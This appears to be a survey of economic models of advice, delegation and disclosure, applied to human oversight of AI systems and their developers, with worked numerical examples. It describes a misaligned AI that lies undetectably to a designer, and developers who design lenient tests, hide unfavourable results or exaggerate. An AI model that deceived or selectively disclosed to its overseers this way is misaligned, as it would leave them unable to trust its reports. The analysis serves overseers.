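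*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) limits what an AI of unknown alignment gets to see. In one example, a designer knows that 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer gives the AI a patient attribute that splits the population 40/60 and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. An aligned AI may reveal that the 40% group are exactly the patients who need treatment, which is worth an average of 0.4 per patient. A misaligned AI may instead report that two thirds of the 60% group need it and nobody else does. This also matches the known 40% overall, so the designer doesn't detect the lie. The designer then treats the whole 60% group, none of whom need it, for an average of −0.6 per patient.

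If the designer can only use this attribute or treat nobody, the AI is worth using when the worst case gets less than 40% of the weight. An intermediate option is to give the AI an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the rest. If only a quarter of patients need treatment, a misaligned AI can then cause wrong treatment for at most 1% of the population, because it cannot plausibly claim that most of the other 99% need treatment. Fudenberg and Liang find that with enough weight on the worst case, the designer should give the AI no information.

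Their designer guards against an AI that wants the opposite of what she wants, a harsher assumption than a modest bias. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) instead weighs expected gains and losses. It finds that delegating particular kinds of problem to a moderately misaligned AI can be rational if the AI is accurate enough or can reach options the human can't.

### Approving or blocking a single proposal

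Overseers of AI often face yes-or-no decisions. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) studies a choice between accepting and rejecting a project, and finds that delegation loses its advantage over consultation. When the person in charge has no information of her own, consulting a biased expert gives the same result as delegating the decision to the expert, provided the advice is informative. When the advice is uninformative, delegation is worse.

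Suppose the developer in the running example does bear some of the harm from a hazard. It loses 30 if a hazardous proposal goes ahead, while the overseer loses 100, and both lose 10 if she blocks a safe one. The overseer wants to block when the probability of a hazard is above 9.1%, but the developer wants her to block only when it is above 25%.

If 5% of proposals are hazardous, she approves by default. She can trust the developer's advice to block, because any risk high enough for the developer to want to block is more than high enough for her. Its advice to approve gives her no reason to depart from her default. She therefore follows both recommendations, and the outcome is the same as if the developer decided. She would also like to block proposals with a risk between 9.1% and 25%, but she can't tell which they are.

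If 30% of proposals are hazardous, she blocks by default, and the developer must persuade her to approve. Its success depends on the average hazard among the proposals it recommends. If that average is 6%, she follows its advice. If it is 15%, she ignores the advice and blocks everything, including the recommended proposals, which the developer would have approved if it had the power to decide.

The trial size was different because she could shave 100,000 users off any recommendation, which gave the adviser a motive to exaggerate. With only two options there is nothing to shave. (If she has information of her own, consultation beats delegation, as the next section explains.)

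### Complex problems

In the trial example, the overseer can work out her own preferred trial size from a single number, the adviser's preferred size. But a patient who learns which treatment the doctor prefers usually can't work out which one would be best for him. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) shows that when the person seeking advice can't make this inference, an expert can get exactly the decision it would make with full authority.

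In one model, each possible action leads to an outcome. The overseer wants an outcome of 0 and the expert wants an outcome of b. As the action increases, the outcome follows a random path that drifts downwards. The expert knows the whole path. The overseer knows only the outcome of doing nothing, the path's average slope and its amount of random variation. The expert recommends the action that leads to b.

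Suppose b is 0.1, so accepting the recommendation costs the overseer 0.01. She knows the expert has stopped short of her ideal and considers going a distance d further. On average this lowers the outcome by d, but it also adds a variance of, say, 0.3d. Her expected loss would be

(0.1 − d)² + 0.3d = 0.01 + 0.1d + d².

This is more than 0.01 for any d above zero, so she accepts the recommendation unchanged, although she knows that it serves the expert. If the added variance were only 0.1d, she could reduce her expected loss to 0.0075 by moving 0.05 beyond the recommendation, so the expert could no longer rely on her to accept it unchanged.

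This calculation assumes that the recommendation tells her nothing about the actions beyond it. Aybas and Callander find that an expert can do even better with recommendations that make the alternatives look worse, and can then get the outcome it prefers even when its bias is large. The equilibrium fails if she learns too much about the alternatives, and it nearly disappears if the expert's preferred outcome is no better for her than doing nothing.

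The overseer loses b² here, as under delegation. She keeps her formal authority but never has a reason to use it. Aybas and Callander apply this to boards of directors that accept a chief executive's strategy without changes. A safety board that approved everything might likewise be neither lazy nor captured, but it would still get the outcomes that the company prefers.

### Language models as advisers

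In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues (2026) had language models play the adviser in the Crawford–Sobel game. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1, the bias and the payoff rule, and wrote one short message. Models received neutral instructions, instructions stressing honesty or instructions to maximise their own payoff. The design used 200 numbers for each combination of instructions and bias (0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12). A statistical program played the overseer and learned from past messages what number each message implied. Including later extensions, eight models produced 39,569 messages.

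By default, the models sent precise messages rather than coarse ones, typically stating the true number plus their bias. For the four models in the original design, the messages conveyed between 78% and 94% of the information about the number, whereas the most informative equilibrium allows 18% to 53%. Telling a model to maximise its own payoff made almost no difference.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues then told the models how many messages the equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. Two other reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3, did so in 20% to 64%. The four models without extended reasoning never did. As a control, the researchers also gave the models a number of messages too large to be possible. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave ranges from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of cases, which suggests that it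 was working out the answer. The others almost never did, so they may only have been following whatever number they were given.

This is weak evidence that language models make honest advisers. The program that played the overseer had learned to subtract the bias, so the model's loss was only b² when it sent an exact message. Vague messages increased that loss, and so did the hint about the equilibrium in 29 of 32 comparisons. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that their results don't show what these models would do where vagueness would benefit them.

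If the overseer took every number literally, the adviser would exaggerate by the amount that suited it. Ottaviani analyses a mixed audience, in which a share p of overseers interpret the advice correctly and the rest follow it blindly. In one equilibrium the adviser reports x + b/(1 − p). With b = 0.1 and half the audience naive, it adds 0.2 to every number. The sophisticated overseers subtract 0.2 and lose nothing, while the naive ones lose 0.04 each. If 90% were sophisticated, the adviser would add 1 and each naive overseer would lose 1. So teaching some overseers to discount an AI's claims could harm those who haven't learned to, although Ottaviani doubts that this holds when the range of possible decisions is limited.

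### Evidence that the adviser can withhold but not fake

Advisers can often provide evidence, such as test logs, audit reports or measurements. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025), every message must be true but can be vague. A developer whose system scored 62 out of 100 on a safety test may report "62", report "above 50" or say nothing, but may not report "80".

Suppose the developer wants the overseer to believe the score is as high as possible, and all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely. If the overseer took silence to mean an average score of 50, every developer with a score above 50 would publish it. Silence would then mean a score below 50, or 25 on average, so developers with scores above 25 would publish too. The argument repeats until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling, and Paul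 Milgrom and Sanford Grossman described it in 1981. The overseer learns the score even though the developer has no duty to disclose it, because she treats silence as bad news.

It also works for the partly aligned adviser in the trial example. She can read any vague statement as the smallest x that fits it, so an adviser who wants a larger trial does best to prove x exactly. The adviser's bias of 0.1, which previously limited it to two messages and caused her a loss of 0.031, now causes her no loss.

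The inference fails if the adviser may honestly have no evidence, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. A developer with a bad result can then pass for one that never ran the test. Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, build on this case, and their formulas give its size. If the developer has a score with probability q, the overseer should treat silence as a score of

100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)),

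and the developer hides every score below that. When q is 50%, silence counts as a score of 41. When q is 90%, it counts as 24, and when q is 99%, as 9. A developer who has the score nine times out of ten can therefore still conceal almost the worst quarter of results. An overseer who makes the developer run the test, or who can at least see that it ran, raises q to 1 and restores the full inference.

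Unravelling also requires the overseer to infer bad news from silence. If she keeps assuming a score of 50 when the developer says nothing, the developer can hide any score below 50.

### Does disclosing a conflict of interest help?

Many rules require advisers to reveal their interests. For example, Li and Liu mention guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that investment advisers must disclose financial conflicts of interest to their clients. But in several models, knowing her adviser's bias can make an overseer worse off.

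In Ottaviani's cheap-talk model, the overseer can lose less when she doesn't know the direction of the adviser's bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 up or 0.1 down, her loss can be as little as 0.0087. If the adviser has to disclose the direction, the overseer corrects for it, the adviser can send only two credible messages, and her loss rises to 0.031. Li and Liu cite an earlier result by Li and Madarász that both sides are better off without disclosure in this setting if the bias is not too large.

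Li and Liu find a different mechanism when the adviser has verifiable evidence. In their model the adviser again wants a decision either b too high or b too low, with equal probability, and it has evidence about x only with probability q. If the overseer doesn't know the direction of the bias, she learns nothing on balance from silence and chooses 0.5. If she knows the bias is upward, she suspects a silent adviser of hiding a low x and chooses a decision below 0.5.

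Suppose b is 0.1 and q is 90%. Without disclosure, an upward-biased adviser conceals x when it lies between 0.3 and 0.5. With disclosure, she chooses 0.32 when the adviser is silent, and it conceals x between 0.12 and 0.32, a range as wide as before. When the adviser has no evidence, the best choice is still 0.5, but she now chooses 0.32 because she suspects it is hiding something. Her expected loss rises from 0.0107 to 0.0140.

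Disclosure helps when the bias is larger. If b is 0.2, her suspicion does make the adviser reveal more evidence, and disclosure lowers her loss from 0.0275 to 0.0192. Disclosure starts to help at a bias of about 0.17 when q is 90% and about 0.23 when q is 50%. It always helps in this model if the adviser is certain to have evidence.

These results depend mostly on uncertainty about the direction of the bias, and an overseer usually knows that a developer wants its product approved. However, Li and Liu report that disclosure can also hurt when every possible bias points the same way, if the biases are small. Disclosure may be more useful for outside experts, whose funding or career plans could bias them in either direction. Even with them, the models suggest that the overseer should first make sure the expert has done the tests.

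### Tests that the adviser designs

A developer may also decide what evidence will exist. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this in 2011 under the name Bayesian persuasion. In their model, the adviser designs a test before anyone knows the result and commits to reporting the result, whatever it is. The overseer knows exactly how the test works.

In the running example with 5% hazards, the overseer approves everything without a test, so the developer has no reason to offer one. If 30% of proposals were hazardous instead, the overseer would block them all and lose 7 per proposal. A perfect test would win approval for the 70% that are safe, but the developer can get more proposals approved with a test that lets some hazards through. The overseer approves proposals that pass the test as long as no more than 1 in 11 of them are hazardous, so the best test for the developer passes every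 safe proposal and just enough hazardous ones to reach that limit.

| | Hazardous | Safe | Total | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 70 | 700 | 770 | 9.1% |
| Fail | 230 | 0 | 230 | 100% |
| All proposals | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |

The developer gets 77% of its proposals approved. The overseer approves 70 hazards in every 1,000 proposals and loses 7 per proposal, the same as if she had blocked everything. So the test is worth nothing to her, even though it catches 77% of hazards and never fails a safe proposal. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) notes that this kind of persuasion often leads to carefully designed partial transparency instead of full disclosure.

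*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) ranks communication between humans and AI by trustworthiness, with cheap talk lowest, verifiable disclosure above it and Bayesian persuasion highest. The example shows that this ranking is a poor guide to what an overseer gains. Under Bayesian persuasion, she can trust a pass to mean exactly what the developer says, but she still gains nothing. Under verifiable disclosure, a developer with a complete set of verifiable results would have had to reveal them all.

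She could do better by setting a standard in advance. If she approves only when at most 1% of passing proposals are hazardous, the developer's best test lets through about 7 hazards in 1,000, and her loss falls to 0.7. The developer still prefers this to having everything blocked. But she must be unable to drop the standard later. Otherwise, if a developer brought her a test whose passes were 5% hazardous, she would be tempted to approve them, because approving them would be better for her than blocking them.

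*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) drops the assumption that the developer commits to one public test. In its model, the adviser runs tests in private and can hide results but not fake them. The overseer doesn't know how many tests it ran. The paper proves that an adviser who always wants approval can do just as well in equilibrium as with a public commitment, as long as it can always run at least one test.

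The developer can get the same result by repeating a stricter test until the proposal passes or no more tests are possible. Suppose that after each test the developer has an even chance of being able to run another, so that it can run two on average. For the same 70 hazardous proposals in 1,000 to pass, each test may pass only about 13% of hazardous proposals instead of 23%. If only one test had been run, a pass would imply a 5.4% chance of a hazard. The overseer allows for the hidden attempts and puts the chance at 9.1%, so she again loses 7.

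Arieli and Stewart also discuss related work on the game in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), in which the adviser commits to one public test and can add private ones. Under a stricter definition of equilibrium, the adviser cannot, in some conditions, do as well as with full commitment.

An overseer who doesn't suspect the repeated attempts does worse. If the developer used the original test, which passes 23% of hazards, and quietly repeated it in the same way, about 38% of hazards would eventually pass. She would approve 114 hazards in every 1,000 proposals and lose 11.4 per proposal, compared with 7 if she blocked everything. Requiring developers to register every test before running it would protect her from this, but it would not make the tests more informative than the developer wants them to be.

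## Should the overseer do the research or leave it to the adviser?

An overseer who distrusts what an adviser tells her can research the question herself. In game-theoretic models, her knowledge then changes what the adviser is willing to say, and her effort changes how hard the adviser works. Either effect can outweigh the benefit of the research.

### How private knowledge can silence an adviser

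*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) gives the overseer in the cheap-talk model a private source of information. Its simplest example fits the trial from the previous section. Suppose the best number of users, x, is equally likely to be 0, 500,000 or 1 million. The adviser knows x and wants about 333,000 more users than the overseer does. Losses are again squared distances in millions.

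If the overseer does no research, the adviser can credibly tell her whether x is zero. She allows no trial if it says x is zero, and a trial with 750,000 users if it says x is not zero. When x is zero, the adviser would like 333,000 users. Its loss is 0.111 if it tells the truth and 0.174 if it lies, because lying leads to a larger trial than even the adviser wants. So it tells the truth, and the overseer's expected loss is 1/24, or about 0.042.

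Suppose she also has a private test that gives the true value 70% of the time. A wrong result is always the middle value if x is at either end, and is equally likely to be either end if x is in the middle.

When x is zero, the adviser now does better by lying. If it says "not zero" and the test reads zero, the overseer concludes that x is 500,000, since the test never reads zero when x is 1 million. If the test reads 500,000, she chooses 650,000. Both figures are closer than 750,000 to the 333,000 that the adviser wants, so its expected loss from lying drops to 0.050, while its loss from telling the truth is still 0.111. The message "not zero" therefore stops being credible, and the adviser reveals nothing in equilibrium. With only her test to rely on, the overseer loses 6/85, or 0.071, about 70% more than when she had only the advice.

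Moreno de Barreda separates two effects on the adviser. The information effect makes exaggeration safer, because the overseer's own knowledge pulls her decision back towards the truth. In the example, her average decision after the lie falls from 750,000 to 545,000, which reduces this part of the adviser's loss from 0.174 to 0.045. The risk effect discourages exaggeration, because the adviser can no longer predict her decision exactly, and this uncertainty adds 0.005 to its loss.

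With squared losses, the information effect is always the larger of the two for an adviser that was previously indifferent between two messages. An adviser can behave differently if its loss rises much more steeply for large errors. In one example, the loss grows with the sixth power of the error, and the adviser tells an informed overseer slightly more than it would tell an uninformed one.

When x can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 million, an adviser with any bias stops giving useful information if the overseer's test is accurate enough. The overseer may still gain overall, since an accurate test can replace the advice. Moreno de Barreda works out a case with a bias of 50,000 users and a test with normally distributed errors. Without the test, the adviser can send three credible messages and the overseer loses 0.0159. With a test whose standard deviation is 300,000 users, the messages are less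 informative and her loss rises to 0.0162. She gains from the test only if its standard deviation is below about 174,000. Below about 90,000, the adviser gives no useful information, but the test is accurate enough that she hardly needs any.

The harm in this case is small, 2% at a standard deviation of 300,000. It comes from research that is good enough to make the adviser less candid but not good enough to make up for the lost advice.

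### Why she can't just promise not to look

The overseer in the three-value example would be better off if she could credibly promise not to use her test. But once the adviser has honestly said "not zero", her expected loss is 0.0625, and looking at the test would lower it to 0.042. The adviser expects her to look, so it wouldn't believe the promise. She would need an arrangement she can't reverse, such as having no access to the data.

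Making the test costly may not solve the problem either. The overseer would then run it only after a vague message. When the adviser exaggerates, it benefits from her research, so it has another reason to be vague. Moreno de Barreda shows that, for biases between 1/12 and 1/4, some intermediate costs lead to less informative advice than a free test does.

### When her own knowledge helps

The result depends on what the overseer knows. Lai (2014), in *Expert advice for amateurs*, studies a decision-maker who knows only whether x is above or below a threshold that the adviser can't see. The advice again becomes more biased, and for some thresholds she ends up worse off. But in Lai's examples, if the adviser's bias is moderate, she gains on average from having this information.

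Moreno de Barreda also describes earlier models in which a decision-maker's own knowledge makes advice more honest. In Watson's model (1996), each side has information the other lacks, so the adviser can't tell which decision would suit it best and prefers to tell the truth. In Olszewski's (2004), the adviser wants to appear honest, and the decision-maker can compare its statements with what she knows.

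In her own model, the overseer's information substitutes for the adviser's, because both concern x. The same is true when an overseer reruns a developer's tests. An overseer who studies something the developer doesn't know, such as how a particular hospital would use the system, is closer to Watson's case.

The overseer's own knowledge is also more useful in yes-or-no decisions. In the running example, the overseer loses 100 and the developer loses 30 if a hazard is approved, and each loses 10 if a safe proposal is blocked. Suppose the developer knows that 40 of 1,000 proposals each have an even chance of being hazardous, while the other 960 contain 30 hazards. If the overseer delegates, or consults the developer without doing research, the developer gets the 40 risky proposals blocked, and the overseer loses an average of 3.2 per proposal.

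Now she adds her own free check, which flags 80% of hazards and 10% of safe proposals. If the developer kept warning her about the 40 risky proposals, she would lose only 1.73. But the developer loses 5 on average with each warning, because half of the blocked proposals are safe. By staying silent, it would have lost 15 without her check, but it loses only 3.5 with it, since she will catch most of the hazards herself. So the developer stops warning her, and she loses 1.95 with the check alone.

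The developer used to warn the overseer about any risk above 25% but now warns her only about risks above 60%. She gets less advice but is still much better off than under delegation, where the developer would decide without seeing her result.

### Research that both sides can see

A public study can change advice on a subject the study doesn't cover. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) considers an adviser whose bias depends on something neither side knows yet, such as future demand.

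Suppose a developer wants about 25,000 more trial users than the overseer does if demand is weak, and 260,000 more if it is strong. The probability of strong demand is about 23%, so the average gap is 80,000. The developer also knows how ready its system is, which the overseer needs to learn. A demand study changes how strongly the developer wants to exaggerate readiness, even though it gives the overseer no information about readiness itself.

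With no study, the developer can send three credible messages about readiness. If a study fully reveals demand, the developer can send five when demand is weak, but its advice is uninformative when demand is strong. The best study in this example is deliberately imprecise. It has two possible reports. One leaves an expected gap of 27,000 users and allows four credible messages, and the other leaves an expected gap of 146,000 and allows two. By Jain and Roy's formulas, the overseer's expected loss is 0.0273 with no study, 0.0259 with a fully revealing study and 0.0243 with the imprecise one.

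The study can spread the gap differently across reports, but it can't reduce the average gap, which depends only on the probability of strong demand. Spreading the gap differently helps because the value of advice falls in steps as the adviser has fewer messages to use.

An imprecise study also gives the overseer a worse forecast of demand. She can avoid this by keeping the raw data private and publishing only a coarse report, under a rule she sets before she sees the data. The developer's incentives depend only on what it can read, so its advice stays just as good. Her loss falls further, to 0.0237.

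In a numerical survey, Jain and Roy found that an imprecise study was best in about 38% of cases. But the best policy depends on how the two sides communicate. Full disclosure is best if an ideally designed mediator passes on the advice. If the overseer can commit in advance to a rule for her decisions, she may do better with no study. The gains also disappear if the two sides reach an equilibrium where she ignores the adviser.

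### Making the adviser investigate

All of these advisers know x, or something about it, from the start. If an adviser has to investigate first, the overseer must also consider how much work it will do. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016), in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, find that an adviser with a small bias can lead her to better decisions than her own research would, even if its tests cost as much as hers.

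In the model, x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and each test succeeds with probability x. In the trial example, x could be both a system's success rate and the best number of users, in millions. After n tests with k successes, the best estimate of x is (k + 1)/(n + 2), and the expected squared error is 1/(6(n + 2)). Suppose each test carries a penalty of 0.01.

| Tests | Loss from error | Loss from error plus cost of tests |
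|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.021 | 0.081 |
| 7 | 0.019 | 0.089 |

An overseer working alone runs two tests, which leaves her with a loss from error of 1/24. A third test would reduce that loss by only 0.0083, which is less than the test costs.

If an adviser runs the tests and reports honestly, its loss is the last column plus b², where b is its bias. The b² doesn't depend on the number of tests, so the adviser would also choose two if free to decide. But suppose the overseer can see how many tests it runs and ignores its advice unless it runs six. If she ignores the advice, she chooses 0.5 and the adviser loses 0.083 plus b². If it runs six tests, it loses 0.081 plus b², so it runs six. It would refuse to run seven, because it would then lose 0.089 plus b². The overseer's loss falls to 1/48, which is half her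 loss from error after doing her own research, and running the tests no longer adds to her loss.

The adviser must also report the results honestly. After six tests, the possible estimates are 1/8 apart. The adviser's ideal decision is higher than the honest estimate by its bias, b, so the adviser gains from claiming one extra success only if b is more than half that gap. It therefore reports honestly if b is at most 1/16, or 62,500 users.

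The overseer's threat to ignore the adviser is consistent with equilibrium, even though five honestly reported tests would still be useful to her. If the adviser expects her to ignore it, it has no reason to send an informative message, and she then has no reason to listen. Argenziano and colleagues compare this with US courts, which require expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts or data. They note that a judge typically disqualifies an expert who falls short instead of allowing limited testimony.

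Milder arrangements can also work. If the bias is below about 0.108 in this example, the adviser runs two tests and reports them fully in the efficient equilibrium it likes best. The overseer's decisions are then as accurate as if she had done her own research, without the effort of doing it. Her decisions are even more accurate in every other efficient equilibrium.

The threat works only because the adviser cares about the decision. A developer that wants a trial of roughly the right size has something to lose if the overseer ignores it. An outside expert with no stake in the outcome would rather be ignored than pay for six tests.

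### When she can't see the effort

If the overseer can't see how many tests the adviser ran, the adviser could claim six and run fewer. Argenziano and colleagues find that the adviser may still run more tests than the overseer would, but the effect is weaker. If each test costs 0.01 and the adviser's bias is below 1/20, there is an equilibrium with three tests, in which the overseer's loss is 1/30.

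In this equilibrium the overseer expects three tests, so the adviser can only lead her to one of four decisions: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. If it secretly runs two tests, its estimates are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which don't match any of these. For an unbiased adviser, skipping the third test reduces its loss by 0.01, but the missing result and the mismatch between estimates and decisions add more than that. Its total loss would be 0.067, compared with 0.063 for three tests. A bias of b reduces this difference by b/15, so at a bias of 1/20 the adviser no longer does worse by secretly running two tests.

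The next table compares the arrangements from the overseer's side.

| Arrangement | Tests | Overseer's loss, including any tests she pays for | Bias for which this holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own research | 2 | 0.062 | Any |
| Delegation | 2 | 0.042 + b² | Any |
| Advice, unobserved effort | 3 | 0.033 | Below 1/20 |
| Advice, observed effort | 6 | 0.021 | Up to 1/16 |

Consultation beats delegation here, whereas delegation did better in most of the previous section's trial examples. In those examples the adviser already knew x, but here it needs an incentive to learn x, and an adviser that makes the decision itself stops after two tests.

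These results also depend on what the adviser can buy. Argenziano and colleagues contrast their model with one by Pei (2015), in which a less detailed version of any investigation is always cheaper. An adviser in Pei's model never pays for details that it would later hide, so it reveals everything it learns. A full report from such an adviser is no sign of a thorough investigation. (Payment can also help with unobserved effort. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Buying Opinions*, show that suitable contracts can induce an agent to learn and honestly report whatever the employer wants, though sometimes at extra cost.)

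### Initiative and control

The overseer's own research can also discourage the adviser from doing any. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows too little to improve on a subordinate's proposal will approve it, so the subordinate has real authority even though the superior could overrule him.

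In their model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. Some projects are so bad that neither would choose a project without knowing the payoffs. If the superior learns the payoffs, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate learns them, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. If neither learns them, no project goes ahead.

Suppose each side's favourite is worth 1 to that side, and the subordinate's favourite is worth 0.8 to the superior on average. He learns the payoffs with probability e at a cost of e²/2, and she learns them with probability E. His work affects the decision only when she remains uninformed, so he chooses e = 1 − E. Her expected benefit before the cost of her research is

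E + 0.8(1 − E)².

If the overseer never investigates, her expected benefit is 0.8. If she learns the payoffs half of the time, it falls to 0.7, because the adviser then works half as hard. Her research makes her better off than no research only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. If the adviser's favourite option were worth 0.5 or less to her, however, more research would always raise her expected benefit.

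She may still investigate too much, because she takes his effort as given when she chooses her own. If her research reduces her benefit by E², she learns the payoffs with probability 1/6 and he learns them with probability 5/6, and her net benefit is 0.69. If her research instead reduces her benefit by 2E², she investigates less, he works harder, and her net benefit rises to 0.76. Aghion and Tirole therefore suggest that having an overloaded superior may benefit an organisation. They also discuss urgent deadlines and a reputation for not interfering in minor matters, which have similar effects.

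In this example, delegation would give the overseer 0.8, since the adviser would then be certain to investigate. With a research cost of E², delegation is better for her as long as his favourite project is worth more than about 0.38 to her. Below that, she loses too much by letting him choose the project.

A subordinate who fears being overruled may also make the overseer's research harder. Aghion and Tirole show that he wants to help her learn only if her favourite project is worth more to him than the chance of getting his own favourite. If her favourite is worth 0.8 to him, his own is worth 1, and he has a 5/6 chance of getting it, he prefers to withhold helpful information.

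All of this concerns a search for the best option, where neither side knows in advance which choice is wrong. Aghion and Tirole contrast this search with monitoring for known misconduct, such as embezzlement or tax evasion, where more checking makes the subordinate behave better. An overseer who inspects an AI's logs for forbidden actions is doing that kind of monitoring. But an overseer who redoes the AI's research on which of several designs to use may discourage useful work, if the AI responds to incentives as the model assumes.

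### Advisers who disagree

An overseer who leaves the research to someone else can also choose whom to ask. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) find that an adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker investigates harder than one who agrees. In their model, the adviser has the same goals as the decision-maker but starts with a different belief about the facts. He may find evidence, which he can withhold but not fake.

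Suppose she expects x to be 0 and he expects it to be 1, both with a variance of 1. A successful investigation gives a measurement of x that also has a variance of 1. Without evidence she chooses 0, which he considers too low by 1. With evidence, each moves halfway from their starting belief towards the measurement, so their disagreement shrinks to 0.5. If both sides see whatever he finds, the evidence is worth this much to him:

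- 0.5 from reduced uncertainty, which an adviser who agreed with her would gain too
- 1² − 0.5² = 0.75 from bringing her closer to his view.

The total is 1.25, so evidence is worth two and a half times as much to this adviser as to one who agrees with the overseer. If she can't see what he finds, he has a further reason to look for evidence. When he reports nothing, she suspects that he is hiding evidence against his view, and she moves her decision away from that view. He can avoid this by finding evidence that he is willing to show.

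However, an adviser who disagrees with the overseer hides some evidence. Che and Kartik prove that the overseer still does better with a small difference of opinion than with none, because the loss from hidden evidence is then negligible compared with the gain from the adviser's extra effort.

They don't find the same for an adviser who agrees with the overseer about the facts but wants a different decision. He doesn't expect the evidence to bring her closer to what he wants. If his findings are public, he works no harder than an adviser who shares her goals. If they are private, he works harder so that she won't suspect him, but he also hides evidence. In one numerical example, small differences in goals make her worse off and only large ones help. So the argument supports consulting a sceptical outside scientist more than relying on a developer that profits from approval.

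Che and Kartik also dispute that delegation encourages initiative. An adviser with the power to decide can act on his opinion without persuading anyone, so evidence is worth less to him (0.5 rather than 1.25 in the numerical example). Aghion and Tirole reach the opposite conclusion because in their model nothing goes ahead if nobody learns anything, so a subordinate with authority still has to investigate.

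Later work favours a less certain adviser. Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, start with a choice between two policies, where the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Learning which is right is worth only 0.1 to an adviser who is already 90% sure, but 0.4 to one who is 60% sure, so the less certain adviser will investigate in more cases.

In their full model, the expert also chooses how precisely to investigate, and his starting belief influences his conclusion. The best expert then leans towards the same option as the person who appoints him, but less strongly, whether he decides or only advises. They suspect that Che and Kartik's result depends on research that either succeeds or fails. With more choice over what to investigate, a disagreeing adviser might look for different evidence rather than more of the same.

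An investigator's bias can also reduce effort. In Jain and Whitmeyer's *Whose Bias?* (2021), a police force that wants a conviction and overestimates the chance of guilt may gather more or less evidence than an unbiased one. It may gather less if it knows that the court is less convinced of guilt and decides that a conviction would take too much work.

### Which arrangement is best

An overseer should do her own research if it costs her much less than it costs the adviser, or if she can't use the adviser's answer. In the testing model, an adviser who runs six observed tests leaves her with a loss of 0.021. To do better alone, she would need tests that cost less than about 0.00075 each, a thirteenth of the adviser's cost. If she can't observe the adviser's effort and it runs three tests, hers would have to cost less than about 0.0021 each. In the trial example, cheap talk is uninformative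 when the bias is 1/4 or more, so she loses no useful advice by doing the research herself.

If an adviser has only a small bias and cares about the outcome, and the overseer can see its work, she should leave the research to it but make the decision herself. Test logs or a registered test plan could show her how much work the adviser did. She would have to set the required amount before hearing the recommendation, and be willing to ignore an adviser that did less.

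The limit on bias matters more when tests take less effort. If each test reduced the adviser's payoff by 0.001, the adviser would run 81 tests rather than be ignored, but it would report all the results exactly only if its bias were below about 6,000 users. With a bias of 50,000, it would fully report at most eight tests. An overseer may therefore have more trouble getting an honest report than getting enough work from an AI that can run many tests with little effort.

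Delegation is best when the adviser already has the information, or when the adviser can't act without investigating and its preferred option is nearly as good for the overseer as her own. Delegation is a poor choice if the adviser can act on its opinion without evidence.

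## How does concern for reputation distort asking and answering?

An adviser can mislead an overseer even if he has no stake in her decision. Advisers want future clients to think they are able and impartial, and overseers want their own superiors to think the same of them. These concerns can distort what advisers say and whether overseers ask them.

Suppose the overseer in the running example consults an outside expert about every proposal. The expert studies each proposal and sees either a warning sign or a reassuring one, and the sign is right 80% of the time. He doesn't care what the overseer decides and gains only when events prove him right.

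Out of 1,000 proposals, he sees a warning sign for 40 of the 50 hazardous ones and 190 of the 950 safe ones. The probability of a hazard after a warning sign is 40/230, or 17.4%. That is above the 9.1% threshold, so the overseer should block the proposal. If he reported every sign honestly, she would lose 2.9 per proposal instead of 5.

But a proposal with a warning sign is still safe 82.6% of the time, so he does better by saying "safe". If he says this about all 1,000 proposals, he is right 95% of the time, rather than the 80% he would get by being honest, but the overseer learns nothing from him. His reward is the same for both kinds of error, while she loses ten times as much from a missed hazard as from a false alarm.

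### Looking able

In the full model of *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), the expert gets no direct reward for being right. An evaluator sees his report, later learns the truth, and uses both to judge his ability. The expert cares only about that judgment, so his best report depends on what the evaluator expects experts to say.

Suppose half of all experts are right 95% of the time and the other half 65%, which averages 80%. If the overseer expects an expert to report honestly, a correct report raises her probability that he is one of the better experts from 50% to 59%, and a wrong one lowers it to 12.5%. After seeing a warning sign, he can expect that probability to average 21% if he reports the sign and 51% if he says "safe". An overseer who understands this learns no more from his report than from that of a developer who wants every proposal approved, so she ignores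 it, and his reputation stays at 50% whatever he says.

By Ottaviani and Sørensen's condition, this expert can be honest only if the prior probability of a hazard is between 20% and 80%. Within that range, whichever sign he sees, the answer it points to is more likely to be true than false. But his advice can change the overseer's decision only if the prior is between about 2.4% and 28.6%. He can therefore be both honest and useful only between 20% and 28.6%, far above the hazard rate in the running example. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory study by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, fits the general pattern. People playing the expert reported more truthfully when the state of the world was more uncertain.

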